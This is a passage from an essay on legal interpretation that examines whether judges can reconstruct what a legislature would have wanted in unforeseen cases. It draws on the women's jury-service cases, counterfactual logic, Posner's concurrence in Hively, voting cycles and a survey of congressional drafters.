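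Massachusetts followed Illinois in *Commonwealth v. Welosky* (1931). Ritter (2002), in *Jury Service and Women's Citizenship before and after the Nineteenth Amendment*, quotes the court's explanation that the amendment had given the vote to "an entirely new class of human beings". In the court's view, these new voters were not "persons" as the jury statute used the word. The Massachusetts statute was not very different from Pennsylvania's, although Schaffer had suggested in *Maxwell* that Massachusetts might have agreed with Pennsylvania if its statute had been similar. It applied to any "person qualified to vote for representatives" to the state legislature, as the state's judges had quoted it in an earlier advisory opinion, *In re Opinion of the Justices*.

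In 1927 the lawyer Burnita Shelton Matthews counted eight states where women became jurors automatically when they gained the vote, according to CSCHS Review (2020), a journal of California legal history. Several courts relied on *Neal v. Delaware* (1880), in which the US Supreme Court held that a statute limiting jury service to electors included Black men once the Fifteenth Amendment gave them the vote. Ritter found that five state courts considered *Neal* in the women's cases and all but the Massachusetts court followed it.

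These courts were mostly arguing about language. A word can keep its meaning while the things it applies to change, as "the president" does after an election. If "elector" meant a person entitled to vote, women were electors from 1920 and the Illinois court was wrong even by its own standard. Heard had treated a fact about the voters of the 1870s, that they were all men, as part of the word's meaning. But the Illinois constitution also required those voters to have lived in the state for a year. If Illinois had later cut this to six months, it is hard to believe a court would have kept the new voters off juries because "electors" used to be people with a year's residence.

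A judge using imaginative reconstruction cannot stop at the words of a statute, because the legislators might have wanted an exception to them. Posner considered the jury statutes in 1986 and thought that women should probably serve. He wrote that the legislators did not intend to have women jurors, but probably did not intend that view to bind everyone for ever. He reasoned that they could easily have limited eligibility to men, and that they most likely did not care much about the sex of jurors and wanted anyone fit to vote to be fit for a jury. Posner called this argument "no more than plausible".

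### Questioning the legislators of 1867

If a judge could simply ask the Pennsylvania legislators who passed the Act of 1867 whether they wanted women on juries, they would almost certainly say no. They had no reason to write "male" before "electors", since all electors were men. This weakens Posner's argument, which relies on how easy it would have been to exclude women expressly. In 1865 the state's legislature had passed a jury Act for six counties that used the phrase "male taxable citizens", presumably because some women paid taxes. That wording suggests that at least some legislators did care about the sex of jurors. However, there is also some evidence against this, because an 1858 Act for Philadelphia referred to "taxable inhabitants" without mentioning sex.

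The judge might instead tell the legislators only that women will gain the vote in 1920, and ask whether the jury list should then include women. Their opinion that voters should serve on juries would now conflict with their opinion that women should not. Some would probably have kept the link between voting and jury service, while others would have asked to add the word "male".

We know a little about how people of the time reacted to the idea. In 1869 the territorial government of Wyoming gave women the vote and made them eligible for juries. A New Orleans newspaper, quoted by Ritter, commented that women could not sit as the peers of men without defying "all the laws of delicacy and propriety". The Wyoming legislators evidently disagreed, but they had themselves chosen to let women vote, while the Pennsylvania legislators would be hearing about a change that other people were going to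 make.

The judge could also tell them everything that happened between 1867 and 1920, including women's entry into business and the professions and the experience of the states where women already voted. This might not persuade them to accept women jurors, since real legislators of the 1920s had the same information and many of them refused. Ritter describes vigorous campaigns by the League of Women Voters and other groups that added only one more state and the District of Columbia during the rest of the decade. The Massachusetts judges had practically invited their legislature to change the law, yet the Office of Jury Commissioner's *Women & the Courts in Massachusetts* gives 1950 as the year women first served there. If the extra information did change the Pennsylvanians' minds, the judge would be consulting people with the opinions of 1920, and he could have found such people without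 imagining them.

So far the judge has asked the imagined legislators about women, but he could instead ask only whether the jury list should change whenever the voter list does. They would probably say yes, because linking the lists saves the legislature the trouble of revising both. This is close to what Posner imagined the legislators thinking. The same legislators could sincerely say that the lists should always match and that women should never be jurors, because in 1867 they had no occasion to notice that these views might conflict.

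The question could be narrower still. In *Maxwell*, the defendants wanted to escape a murder indictment because one of the grand jurors was a woman. Even a legislator who disapproved of women jurors might not have wanted them to escape it for that reason.

### Which imagined world is closest?

Philosophers have closely studied statements of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" since the 1940s. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory, which Canale and Tuzet apply to legislatures in *Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals*. The theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Lewis's example is the claim that kangaroos would fall over if they had no tails. To find out whether it is true, we imagine worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as much as possible, and see whether the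 kangaroos fall over there. We ignore worlds where tailless kangaroos use crutches, because those worlds differ from ours more than they need to.

In Stalnaker's version, we pick the single closest world in which A is true and check whether C is true there. Lewis doubted that there is always a single closest world. On his definition, if A is possible, the statement is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C.

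The difference matters when two possible worlds are equally close to ours. W. V. Quine's example concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A world in which both are Italian seems as close to ours as one in which both are French. Under Lewis's definition, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and false that Verdi would have been French. Stalnaker preferred to call such statements neither true nor false. Neither account gives a judge a way to decide a case that involves such a tie.

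We may well be unable to tell whether the legislators would have wanted women who could vote to serve on juries. In 1867 Kansas was about to hold a referendum on votes for women. Suppose a member of the Pennsylvania legislature had mentioned this. In one possible world, his colleagues insert "male" to be safe. In another, they reply that a woman fit to vote would be fit for a jury. Both worlds are like ours until he speaks, and we don't know enough about the legislators to say which response would be more in character.

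Lewis later suggested a way to rank worlds that suits most everyday examples. We keep history as it was until shortly before the imagined event, allow a small departure that brings the event about, and let things run on from there. Applied to a statute, this would leave the legislators with all the opinions they actually had and add only the thought of the new case. This is a reasonable way to do imaginative reconstruction, and it rules out giving the legislators of 1867 the knowledge and opinions of 1920. But the ranking is meant to capture how people ordinarily reason about what would have happened, and no rule of American law requires judges to adopt it. A judge who thinks that jury service should follow the vote will keep the legislators' wish for matching lists and let their opinion of women change. Another judge will do the reverse, and the logic of counterfactuals permits either.

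Canale and Tuzet think that lawyers should first say which legislature they mean. It may be the historical body that passed the statute, a fictional one that keeps the present law consistent, or a fictional one that avoids unjust or absurd results. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, the case of the murdering heir, the New York court seemed to mean the historical legislators. But its argument fitted the fictional legislatures better, because it relied on the maxim that nobody should profit from a wrong and on the absurdity of rewarding murder. The dissenting judge objected that disinheriting the heir would punish him further for his crime, and a real legislator might conceivably have agreed.

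They also propose a strict test. A court may rely on what the legislature would have decided only if it would have decided the same way in all of the nearest possible worlds, where nearness depends on the facts that would have influenced the decision. If the decision would differ among those worlds, the claim about the legislature is not necessarily false, but it gives the court no reason to decide either way. This is a more precise form of Hand's rule that a judge in doubt must stop. The creditor's case in *Cabell* passes easily, since nobody can file a claim before the debt exists. The case for women jurors fails if the judge means the historical legislators of 1867, but passes if the judge means a legislature that keeps the law of 1921 consistent, since by then the law treated women as full members of the electorate.

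### Dworkin, Stoljar and the children's game

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges would do better to stop asking what the legislature would have done. In chapter 9 of *Law's Empire* (1986) he invented a judge called Hermes, who treats a statute as a message and tries to carry out its senders' intentions. Hermes finds that the senders' convictions conflict, much as the Pennsylvanians' do. To decide which convictions should govern, he has to work out which of them best justify the statute, and that means reasoning about political morality. Canale and Tuzet summarise Dworkin's advice as asking what the legislature should have done. He thought that judges' political convictions already shaped their answers about what it would have done, so it was better to use them directly. In an earlier essay he had gone further, arguing that judges should choose the result that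 better fits the principles behind a statute even if the legislature would in fact have chosen the other.

Dworkin was right that somebody has to choose which of the legislators' opinions to keep fixed, and that the choice is political. But this doesn't mean that judges' preferences must decide each case. A judge could adopt a general policy of adding only the new facts and leaving every opinion as it was, and apply it whether or not he liked the results. He would need a political argument for the policy, but not a new one for each case. Dworkin's criticism is more damaging to a judge who assumes the legislators know about the fifty years after enactment only when that helps the side he favours.

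The philosopher Natalie Stoljar objects to the method on logical grounds. She targets intentionalism, the view that a law's meaning depends on what its makers intended. When the makers had no intention about a case, intentionalists have to ask what they would have intended. According to Stoljar, whose argument Canale and Tuzet discuss, that question has no determinate answer if two possible worlds are equally close to ours and the lawmakers decide differently in them. Better archives would not help in that case, because there is no answer to find. Textualists have a related doubt. According to Manning's *Constitutional Structure and Statutory Formalism* (1999), they think it is impossible to construct a meaningful test of what Congress would have done.

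An intentionalist can answer that vagueness has limits. "Bald" is a vague word, but some people are certainly bald. Likewise, we can be sure about the creditor in *Cabell* even if we can't be sure about women jurors. An intentionalist who gives this answer concedes that the method will fail in many difficult cases and claims only that it sometimes works.

A better reply can draw on a short remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He plainly need not have, because he already disapproved of children gambling, and the order depended on that attitude whether or not he was thinking about it. When he says "I didn't mean that",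 he is telling the truth about what he meant at the time, and he doesn't have to guess what he would have said in other circumstances.

If this is right, what the legislators would have said is evidence of something they already thought, and the judge should hold fixed the attitudes they had when they passed the statute. If the parent takes up gambling ten years later and comes to see no harm in it, his new opinion does not change what he originally asked for. Similarly, a legislator who would have approved of women jurors only after fifty years of persuasion did not approve of them in 1867.

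The reply works for the dice because the parent has only one relevant attitude, and a strong one. The parent can also come into the room and object. The Pennsylvania legislators had one attitude to women jurors and another to matching lists, and their views in 1867 may not have settled which should give way. An intentionalist who takes the remark seriously also has to accept its results when the old attitudes are ugly. If the legislators' objection to women jurors was much stronger than their wish for a simple rule, women stay off the jury. Someone who still wants to follow the enacting legislature can avoid this result only by showing that the legislature did not want its own attitudes to govern later cases.

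### What counts as "immoral"

Posner called this the problem of "intention about intention". A clearer name is intention about interpretation, meaning how freely lawmakers wanted later readers to apply their words, as distinct from what they wanted in a particular case. Posner illustrated it with the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Even if we knew for certain that the legislators who passed it did not want it to forbid segregated schools, we would still have to ask whether they wanted judges to be bound by that opinion or to use the knowledge and preferences of later generations. "Who knows?" he wrote. They probably did not think about the distant future.

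His other example was the Mann Act of 1910, which made it a federal crime to take a woman across a state line for prostitution or other "immoral" purposes. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two men who had taken their girlfriends from California to Nevada, although no money was involved. Most members of the 1910 Congress would have called such a trip immoral, but by the 1980s many Americans would not have. A judge who asks what Congress wanted has to know whether it meant to forbid what its own members thought immoral or whatever people considered immoral at the time of the trip.

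Posner offered an argument for applying current morals. The main purpose of the Act was to support the states' own regulation of sex and the family, so the federal ban should change as that regulation changed. But he added that this was only an argument, since nobody had good information about what Congress wanted courts to do when sexual morals changed. It also supports following state law more than public opinion, and the two can differ for decades when legislatures leave old offences on the books. In November 1986, a few weeks after Posner's lecture, Congress replaced the word "immoral" with a reference to sexual activity for which someone could be charged with a crime. That ties the Act to whatever the criminal law forbids at the time, much as Posner suggested, but it is evidence of what the Congress of 1986 wanted, not the Congress that passed the Act.

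Where the enacting legislators had no view about interpretation, a judge who tries to reconstruct one must again decide how much to assume they know. If he asks the Congress of 1910 whether courts should keep the word "immoral" up to date, without saying how morals will change, its members might agree that they should. If he tells them that by 1987 unmarried couples will travel together openly and few people will mind, some of them would demand that courts keep to the standards of 1910.

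The wording of a statute can help, as it does with the minimum age for a president. Canale and Tuzet mention a rule from the legal philosopher Moreso, who would resolve doubts about a detailed text by looking for the lawmakers' precise intention, but allow more room for later circumstances when the text is abstract. The rule is sensible but does not settle the jury cases. "Elector" is a precise word, since officials can check whether someone is entitled to vote, but the people it applies to change whenever the right to vote does.

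A judge should also be more suspicious of himself here than elsewhere. If he decides that the legislators wanted later judges to apply "immoral" by the standards of the judges' own day, he can consult present opinion, including his own, and still say that he is obeying Congress. He therefore needs better evidence for this claim than for an ordinary claim about what the legislators wanted in a particular case, although he will usually have less.

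### What Posner conceded in *Hively*

By the end of his judicial career, Posner had stopped making that claim in cases where he did not believe it. Kimberly Hively, who taught part-time at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, brought one such case. The college had rejected her for several full-time jobs and later let her contract lapse, and she alleged that it did so because she was a lesbian. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of a person's sex. It does not mention sexual orientation, and for decades the federal appeals courts had agreed that the statute did not cover it.

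In April 2017, in *Hively v. Ivy Tech*, the full appeals court in Chicago overruled its earlier decisions and let Hively's case go ahead. Chief Judge Diane Wood, writing for the majority, relied on later Supreme Court decisions about sex discrimination and compared Hively with a man attracted to women, whom the college would presumably have treated better. Judge Joel Flaum thought the words of the Act were enough. Posner joined the majority but wrote separately to suggest a more straightforward route.

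Posner distinguished three kinds of interpretation. First, a judge may look for the meaning the legislators intended. Second, a judge may follow an intention they left unexpressed, as when everyone understands that a ban on vehicles in the park does not apply to an ambulance. The ambulance is a case for imaginative reconstruction. Third, a judge may give old words a new meaning to suit present needs. Posner called this "judicial interpretive updating" and placed *Hively* in this category.

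He used his own memory to show that the legislators of 1964 had not been thinking of gay people. He had finished law school two years before the Act, and if asked then whether he had ever met a lesbian, he would have answered that he had met them only in Proust. "Sex" in 1964 meant being a man or a woman, and people came to understand sex discrimination more broadly later, so he did not suggest that Congress had failed to see what its words implied. He wanted the judges to admit that they were giving the Act a meaning "that the Congress that enacted it would not have accepted", and said they were not the "obedient servants" of the Congress of 1963 to 1965.

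The concession depends on what the imagined Congress knows. Posner was surely right about the legislators as they were, since in 1964 every state except Illinois still treated sex between men as a crime. But he could also have asked what they would have intended had they known about the next fifty years. The law professor Imwinkelried gives a definition in *A more modest proposal than a common law* that would allow something like this. He asks what intention a person would probably have formed after foreseeing "the circumstances that came to pass", an idea he thinks underlies Posner's original method. He presents this as more modest than Judge Guido Calabresi's proposal that courts openly update obsolete statutes. It is more modest only if the legislators keep their own values when they learn the new facts. If they also absorb the changes in moral opinion, they will approve of whatever a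 judge of 2017 approves of, and the judge will have updated the statute while appearing to obey it. Posner refused to do this, and his candour makes his opinion easier to criticise.

Judge Diane Sykes criticised it in a dissent that two colleagues joined. She agreed that the legislators' private intentions did not matter, but thought judges had to apply the words as a reasonable person would have understood them in 1964. In her view, both Wood and Posner had amended the statute, though only Posner had admitted it. *Hively v. Ivy Tech Community College* (2018), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, puts more weight on the differences between the judges who ruled for Hively. Three years after *Hively*, Justice Gorsuch reached the same result in *Bostock* from the words of the Act, so he did not need to reconstruct what Congress would have wanted or update the statute.

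In 1983 Posner said that judges should not update statutes to reflect present values. In 1986 he was less sure how much freedom legislators wanted judges to have, but he still defended allowing women on juries with a guess about the people who wrote the jury statutes. By 1990 he was giving more weight to the consequences of a decision, and in 2007 Manning described two distinct styles in Posner's opinions.

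The change was not steady. *The Incoherence of Antonin Scalia* (Posner, 2012), a hostile review of a book by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, argued that judges thwart a legislature when they refuse to apply its statute to an unforeseen situation within the statute's aim. That was still an argument from loyalty to the legislature. But Posner also wrote that judges are not competent historians, and that a judge who faces a question he cannot answer will accept the evidence for what he already believes and reject the rest. He was attacking the search for original meaning, but the point applies equally to a judge who tries to work out what a Congress of the 1890s would have said. Blackman (2017), who thought it unethical of Posner to discuss *Hively* while it was pending, reports in *Judge Posner's Judicial Interpretive Updating* that Posner told a conference of law professors that January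 that courts should simply pick the most sensible interpretation of a statute.

Posner also changed how he used the Sherman Act. In 1983 it was his example of a statute in which Congress wanted courts to develop the law. In *Hively* (2017) he used it as a precedent for reinterpreting Title VII. Sykes answered that Congress had given judges that kind of power in only a handful of statutes, and that Title VII was not one of them. Her objection concerned how Congress intended judges to interpret the statute, so Posner's 1983 approach would have required him to answer with evidence of what the Congress of 1964 wanted judges to do. He offered none, and wrote instead that courts update old statutes fairly often and that leaving the whole job to Congress would burden it too much.

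## Whether a legislature of many members has an answer to reconstruct

When Posner wrote in *Hively* that the Congress of 1964 would not have accepted a certain reading of Title VII, he spoke of several hundred people as if they had one opinion. Lawyers often do this, usually without harm, but a judge can reconstruct what "Congress" would have said about an unforeseen case only if there is an answer. An old objection to the method is that there isn't one, because a legislature reaches decisions by vote and has no single mind.

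The American law professor Max Radin, whom Manning quotes in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), argued in 1930 that hundreds of legislators who vote for the same general words are very unlikely to have the same situations in mind, and even less likely to have all thought of the disputed case and settled it in the same way. Suppose that six committee members approved every word of a bill and the legislature then passed it without debate. Even if we knew everything the six were thinking, we would know only that four or five hundred others had gone along with them, perhaps for hundreds of different reasons.

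A judge using imaginative reconstruction can accept all of this. Hand said much the same in *Klinger*, and he asked what the legislators would have said because they had usually not thought about the question before the court. Easterbrook's objection is more serious because it also applies to what they would have said.

### Easterbrook's objection and a vote about scooters

Easterbrook made the objection in "Statutes' Domains", the 1983 article in which he also proposed that judges not apply a statute unless it expressly covers the case. *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives* describes the article as a foundation of both textualism and public choice, the use of economics to study politics. Easterbrook drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on how groups combine their members' preferences. Even if every member of a group ranks the options consistently, one majority may prefer A to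 B, another B to C, and another C to A.

Suppose a town council long ago banned vehicles from the park, and electric scooters have since appeared. The council could ban them (B), license them (L) or allow them freely (A). It has nine members in three equal blocs. The cautious members think scooters are dangerous but would settle for licences, so they rank the options B, L, A. The moderate members like licences best and a ban least (L, A, B). The thrifty members would prefer to allow scooters freely, but would rather ban them than pay for a licensing office (A, B, L).

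| Vote | Bloc or blocs in favour of each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or license | Ban: cautious, thrifty. License: moderate. | Ban wins, 6–3 |
| License or allow | License: cautious, moderate. Allow: thrifty. | License wins, 6–3 |
| Allow or ban | Allow: moderate, thrifty. Ban: cautious. | Allow wins, 6–3 |

Every option loses to one of the others by two blocs to one, so the result depends on the order of voting. If the council first chooses between banning and licensing, banning wins, then loses to allowing. If it starts with licensing and allowing, licensing wins, then loses to banning. If it starts with allowing and banning, allowing wins, then loses to licensing. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome.

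That assumes everyone votes honestly. If the council first votes between banning and licensing, the cautious members can see that a ban would lose the next vote and leave scooters unrestricted, which they like least. So they may vote for licensing, which wins both votes. A judge who knew every member's ranking and the order of voting would still have to guess how strategically the members would have voted.

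Legislators also trade votes. Suppose the cautious members badly want a road crossing outside the school and the thrifty members think it too expensive. The cautious members might agree to unrestricted scooters in return for the crossing, and allowing scooters would then beat both alternatives. Without a crossing to bargain over, they would not make that deal. The council never voted on scooters, so to predict how it would have voted, the judge would have to know what other business would have been before it at the time.

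In Congress, reconstruction is also complicated by committees, two chambers, the threat of a filibuster or presidential veto, and competition for floor time. As Manning reports, Easterbrook did not think these complications made a statute impossible to understand, but he thought predictions of how legislators would have decided a question they never decided would be "little more than wild guesses".

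Real statutes also depend on agendas and bargains. The council's original ban on vehicles might have lost if someone had proposed a different rule first. But the council did vote for the ban, and the law treats that result as binding however the members reached it. The council never voted on scooters, so Easterbrook's argument is stronger against imaginative reconstruction than against ordinary statutory interpretation.

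A circle is possible, but nothing shows that it is common. Three blocs can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a circle. Real preferences are not random, and they often follow a pattern that prevents one. The park circle exists only because the thrifty members dislike the compromise, licensing, more than either extreme. If they had ranked it second, it would have beaten both other options, and a judge could fairly have called it the council's preference.

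### A court has fewer options than a council

A judge in the scooter case also has a simpler choice than the council. The judge has to decide only whether someone who rode a scooter through the park broke the ordinance, because a court cannot set up a licensing office. Six of the nine members prefer allowing scooters to banning them. A choice between two options cannot produce a circle, so a judge who knew the members' rankings would have an answer even though the council might never have reached one.

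This suits the question Hand and Posner asked, which was how the legislators would have wanted the existing statute applied. That question is easier to answer than what new statute they would have passed. Congress would often have passed none, because a bill can fail at so many points, but its members could still have preferred one party in a lawsuit over the other.

The reply has limits. The judge still has to find out what the rankings were, and records of debates seldom contain them. Many cases also have more than two possible rulings. Judges applying the Sherman Act, for example, had to choose among many possible standards for deciding which restraints of trade were unreasonable. In such cases, the outcome could again depend on the order in which the imagined legislators considered the options.

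### Do institutions have purposes?

Posner replied in his 1986 lecture that institutions act with purpose. We can say that a company wants to enter a new market even if its directors support the move for different reasons. Gluck and Bressman quote Justice Stephen Breyer, who thought it "not conceptually difficult" to attribute a purpose to a corporate body such as Congress.

That is a good answer to the claim that a group cannot have a purpose. The council banned vehicles to protect people on foot, whatever private reasons its members had. But all nine members could share that purpose and still disagree about scooters, since they might differ over how dangerous scooters are or how much a licensing office is worth. Posner's reply therefore doesn't show that the council had an answer about scooters for a judge to reconstruct, which his method requires.

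The comparison with companies has another weakness. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Posner that a group can have an intention that not all its members share, so adding up individual opinions is the wrong test. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have accepted an arrangement in which its chief lawyer handles such things. But Doerfler finds no similar arrangement in Congress. Its members have not agreed to treat a sponsor's views as their own, and they have no way to reconcile the aims of the committee that drafted a bill with those of the people who later amended it.

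Still, we can hardly read a statute without attributing aims to somebody. Doerfler's example is the War Powers Resolution, which requires the President to stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days. One exception is if Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks that declaration lets a president fight indefinitely somewhere else. We know this because we understand what the Resolution is for, much as Hand understood that the dates in *Cabell* were written for an earlier war.

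Doerfler proposes treating legislative intent as a useful fiction. When children play cops and robbers, whether Mary "has a gun" may depend on whether she is holding a twig. In the same way, lawyers can pretend that a statute had a single author and ask what its wording suggests about that author's aims. The pretence has rules, so a judge cannot attribute just anything to the author. But it differs from imaginative reconstruction, because the pretend author has no political allies, made no bargains and did not live through the events of 1940. Doerfler presents the idea as a refinement of what textualists do.

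### A shared plan and a shared understanding

Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, gave a fuller defence of legislative intention in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), which Manning summarises. Ekins agrees that adding up the members' separate intentions does not give the legislature's intention. He thinks legislators form a joint intention by adopting a procedure for choosing a plan, such as a vote on a bill. The legislature then intends the plan in the bill, which in a well-run legislature should be as coherent as if one person had chosen it.

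On this view, members who voted against the council's ordinance still belong to a body that adopted it. The plan may also cover things that nobody discussed. If the ordinance has exceptions for wheelchairs and for gardeners' carts moving at walking pace, a judge can infer that the council was more worried about speed than wheels, and can apply that reasoning to scooters. But if the members never planned for licences, the judge cannot learn from the plan whether they would have wanted them. Ekins shows how a legislature can mean something by its statute, and that meaning covers some unforeseen cases, but others require a choice that the plan does not contain.

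Ekins describes an ideal legislature, and he accepts that Congress is some way from it. So many people can block a bill in Congress that the resulting statute may not be coherent, whereas Parliament may deserve the presumption that its choices were reasoned. Ekins still wants judges to presume that American statutes are coherent, and Manning objects that Ekins never explains why. This objection is strong for a thousand-page Act assembled by several committees but weaker for a short Act on one subject.

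Seidenfeld, in *Textualism's Theoretical Bankruptcy and Its Implication for Statutory Interpretation* (2020), more directly answers Manning, who had argued, most pointedly in a 2017 essay, that legislative intent is an incoherent idea. Seidenfeld asks us to imagine that every member of Congress honestly understood a statute to mean X, and that everyone agrees the evidence proves it. A textualist judge then decides that the most likely public meaning was Y. If the judge applies Y, the result is a law that no legislator thought Congress was enacting. Seidenfeld concludes that an understanding shared by every member counts as the intent of the body, though he admits that such agreement may be extremely rare.

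This example shows that collective intent is possible. It does not show that a legislature has an intention about a case nobody considered, because the legislators in the example already had a view of what their words meant. But the reasoning extends to imaginative reconstruction. If every legislator would have given the same answer about a new case, it would be odd to say that the legislature had no answer merely because it has more than one member.

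Seidenfeld separates what legislators understood from what they wanted. According to a familiar story, which some recent scholars dispute, southern Democrats added a ban on sex discrimination to Title VII, hoping to make the whole bill unacceptable. Moderates voted for the bill anyway, and the ban became law although most members would have preferred a bill without it. Nobody concludes from this that Title VII permits sex discrimination. If the story is true, a judge who asked what most members would have wanted in each unforeseen case might keep narrowing a ban that they had knowingly passed. The judge has to treat Congress's decision as fixed, including the parts members disliked, and imagine their views only on what it left open.

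### How widely lawyers share the doubt

In his 2015 essay Manning argued that textualists are far from alone in doubting legislative intent. He found the same doubt among scholars who agree about little else:

- Radin was a legal realist, one of a group who stressed how much policy judges make.
- William Eskridge and Philip Frickey, who favour a flexible and practical approach, point out that members of Congress vote for bills out of party loyalty, in return for favours or to avoid angry constituents, as well as from conviction. The House and the Senate are also two different groups of people.
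- Dworkin asked whose thoughts should count. Those of members who voted against the bill? Those of the President who signed it, or of the lobbyists? A judge who had a complete list would still need a way to combine it, such as following a group large enough to pass the bill alone, the largest group, or an imaginary average member.
- Hart and Sacks thought that in most hard cases the legislature had no intent about the matter.

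Hart and Sacks, the last entry, told judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people with reasonable purposes. Manning shows that they meant this as advice about the attitude judges should take, not as a description of legislatures. Yet they were also sceptical of imaginative reconstruction. They asked whether a court trying to work out what a legislature would have done should consider that legislature's political structure and the strength of the pressure groups at the time. Posner would have said yes, at least when the evidence was good, but Hart and Sacks doubted that a court could do it.

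Manning concludes that "legislative intent" is a metaphor, and that neither textualists nor purposivists are uncovering a decision Congress secretly made. Facts about Congress cannot settle what it intended until someone decides which facts count, and that decision depends on a view of how courts and legislatures should divide their work. Textualists count the enacted words because doing so lets legislators record a compromise precisely. Purposivists count the policy because Congress passes laws to make policy.

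Much of this does not count against imaginative reconstruction. Most of the scholars Manning cites deny that Congress actually decided the questions that reach the courts, and a judge who turns to imaginative reconstruction has already accepted that. Only some of them, chiefly Easterbrook, Dworkin, and Hart and Sacks, also doubt that we can say what Congress would have decided, and they had hard cases in mind. Although *Cabell* reached the Supreme Court, it is hard to believe that any of these scholars would have been unsure whether Congress wanted creditors to file claims before their debts existed.

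A judge cannot present a reconstruction as a plain report of fact, because giving more weight to a bill's supporters than to its opponents, or to a committee than to the members who relied on it, is a choice that needs defending. Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor whose work Manning discusses, defends one such choice without claiming to find an intent. He argues that if a statute leaves a judge with discretion, the judge should know how legislators analysed the problem, since the alternative is to exercise the same discretion in ignorance. On this view, most of the research in Posner's procedure is still worth doing, but its results should inform the judge's decision, not dictate it.

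### What congressional drafters know and expect

Most of this debate relies on assumptions about how Congress works. Gluck and Bressman tested some of them in the survey already cited on the canons. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they asked each of the 137 staff the same 171 questions, mostly in person, and invited them to explain their answers. Fifty-four of the staff worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 in nonpartisan jobs. They came almost equally from the House and the Senate, and covered 26 committees and the two Offices of Legislative Counsel, whose professional drafters write much of the statutory text.

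The researchers estimated that Congress had about 650 lawyers in such posts, so they reached roughly a fifth of them. Those who took part seemed older than their colleagues and seemed to have attended higher-ranked law schools, though the data were incomplete. A more basic limitation is that the researchers interviewed no elected members. They doubted that many members would agree to take part, and members do not draft the text anyway.

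| What the staff told the researchers | Share |
|---|---|
| The complexity of an issue leads to ambiguity in statutes | 93% |
| Lack of time leads to ambiguity | 92% |
| The wish to let an agency fill a gap leads to ambiguity | 91% |
| Not knowing the best answer leads to ambiguity | 77% |
| Legislative history serves to shape how agencies interpret a statute | 94% |
| Legislative history serves to shape how a statute applies to unforeseeable developments | over 77% |
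| Committee reports supporting a bill are very reliable | 69% |
| Floor statements by party leaders are very reliable | 12% |
| Drafters always or often intend words to have the same meaning across unrelated statutes | 9% |

The figure about unforeseeable developments is the strongest support here for imaginative reconstruction. Most of these drafters expect surprises and write committee reports partly to help others deal with them. A judge who consults such a report about an unforeseen case is using it in one of the ways its writers intended. The high rating for committee reports also makes sense, because several people, often from both parties, have had a chance to object to their contents. The staff were much warier of speeches, and one remarked that "people will say anything" in an exchange staged to win over a wavering member.

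But relying on a report for information is different from letting its writers decide new questions. The staff said members deal with policy in general terms and leave the wording to others. "The very best members don't even read the text, they all just read summaries," one staffer said. In a second article, which Manning discusses, Gluck and Bressman described how members often agree on a policy before anyone writes a bill, and their staff then send an outline to the professional drafters. A judge may therefore find agreement among members about what a statute is for, but is unlikely to find any about a detail such as the filing date in *Locke*.

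The survey offers less support to judges who see themselves as finishing Congress's work. The staff regarded government agencies as the main interpreters of statutes and generally did not see courts as welcome partners. If the members they worked for agreed, the Congress of 2012 might have answered many questions about unforeseen cases by referring them to the agency. For forty years, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court abandoned it in 2024, so judges must now decide some questions that these drafters expected to leave to agencies.

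The researchers asked drafters when they mean an agency to fill a gap, but Manning faults them for not making drafters choose between an agency and a court for the gaps that always remain. Someone who would rather not have judges fill gaps may still want them to do it sensibly when a case is already in court. The staff also disagreed among themselves, with three-fifths wanting Congress, not an agency, to resolve questions of major importance. A judge interpreting a particular statute cannot tell whether its drafter was in that majority, or how to combine the views of several drafters who differed.

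The survey is more useful for exposing bad evidence of legislative intent than for establishing that intent. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a civil rights statute allowing courts to award "attorney's fees" did not cover the fees of expert witnesses, because many other statutes mentioned both kinds of fee. Gluck and Bressman found that 37 of the 41 statutes the Court compared had come from different committees, and the staff called committees "islands" that seldom communicate. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence of whether the people who wrote the civil rights provision meant to leave out experts.

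That does not mean the legislators would have included expert fees. Some supporters might have thought experts essential to civil rights cases, while others might have worried about the cost to local governments. Manning agrees that Congress probably never considered the point. He does not set out to defend the Court's approach, but he notes that someone easily could on other grounds. If judges always treat the two phrases as different, Congress has an easy and predictable way to choose between them. Such a rule may be good policy for future statutes, but it does not show what the earlier Congress would have wanted.

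### When the members' answers add up

A judge can be fairly confident of a legislature's collective answer when it would be the same whoever set the agenda. This is easiest to establish when no sizeable group had a reason to want the alternative, as in *Cabell* or the case of the airman who tried to rely on a one-day gap between two laws. The judge then does not need to know the order of voting or how many votes each faction had. Where the members did disagree, the judge can rely on the compromise they reached if its terms can still be identified.

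When the choice is simply between two rulings, a judge may also be able to identify which one a majority would have preferred. This requires evidence about the members whose votes the bill needed to pass. Enthusiasts would have supported almost any version, so they are a poor guide to what those members wanted. Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast, whom Manning cites, advise judges to look for statements by the pivotal members, who have the strongest incentive to explain accurately what they were agreeing to. In the embroidery case, for example, the Senate's vote to restrict home work was good evidence of what senators wanted, but not of what the House wanted, because the House had passed a different bill.

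In *Fishgold*, an answer probably existed, but Judges Hand and Chase lacked the evidence to find it. If someone had asked the members of Congress in 1940 whether a returning soldier should keep working while a man hired six weeks before him went home unpaid, more of them would presumably have favoured one side than the other.

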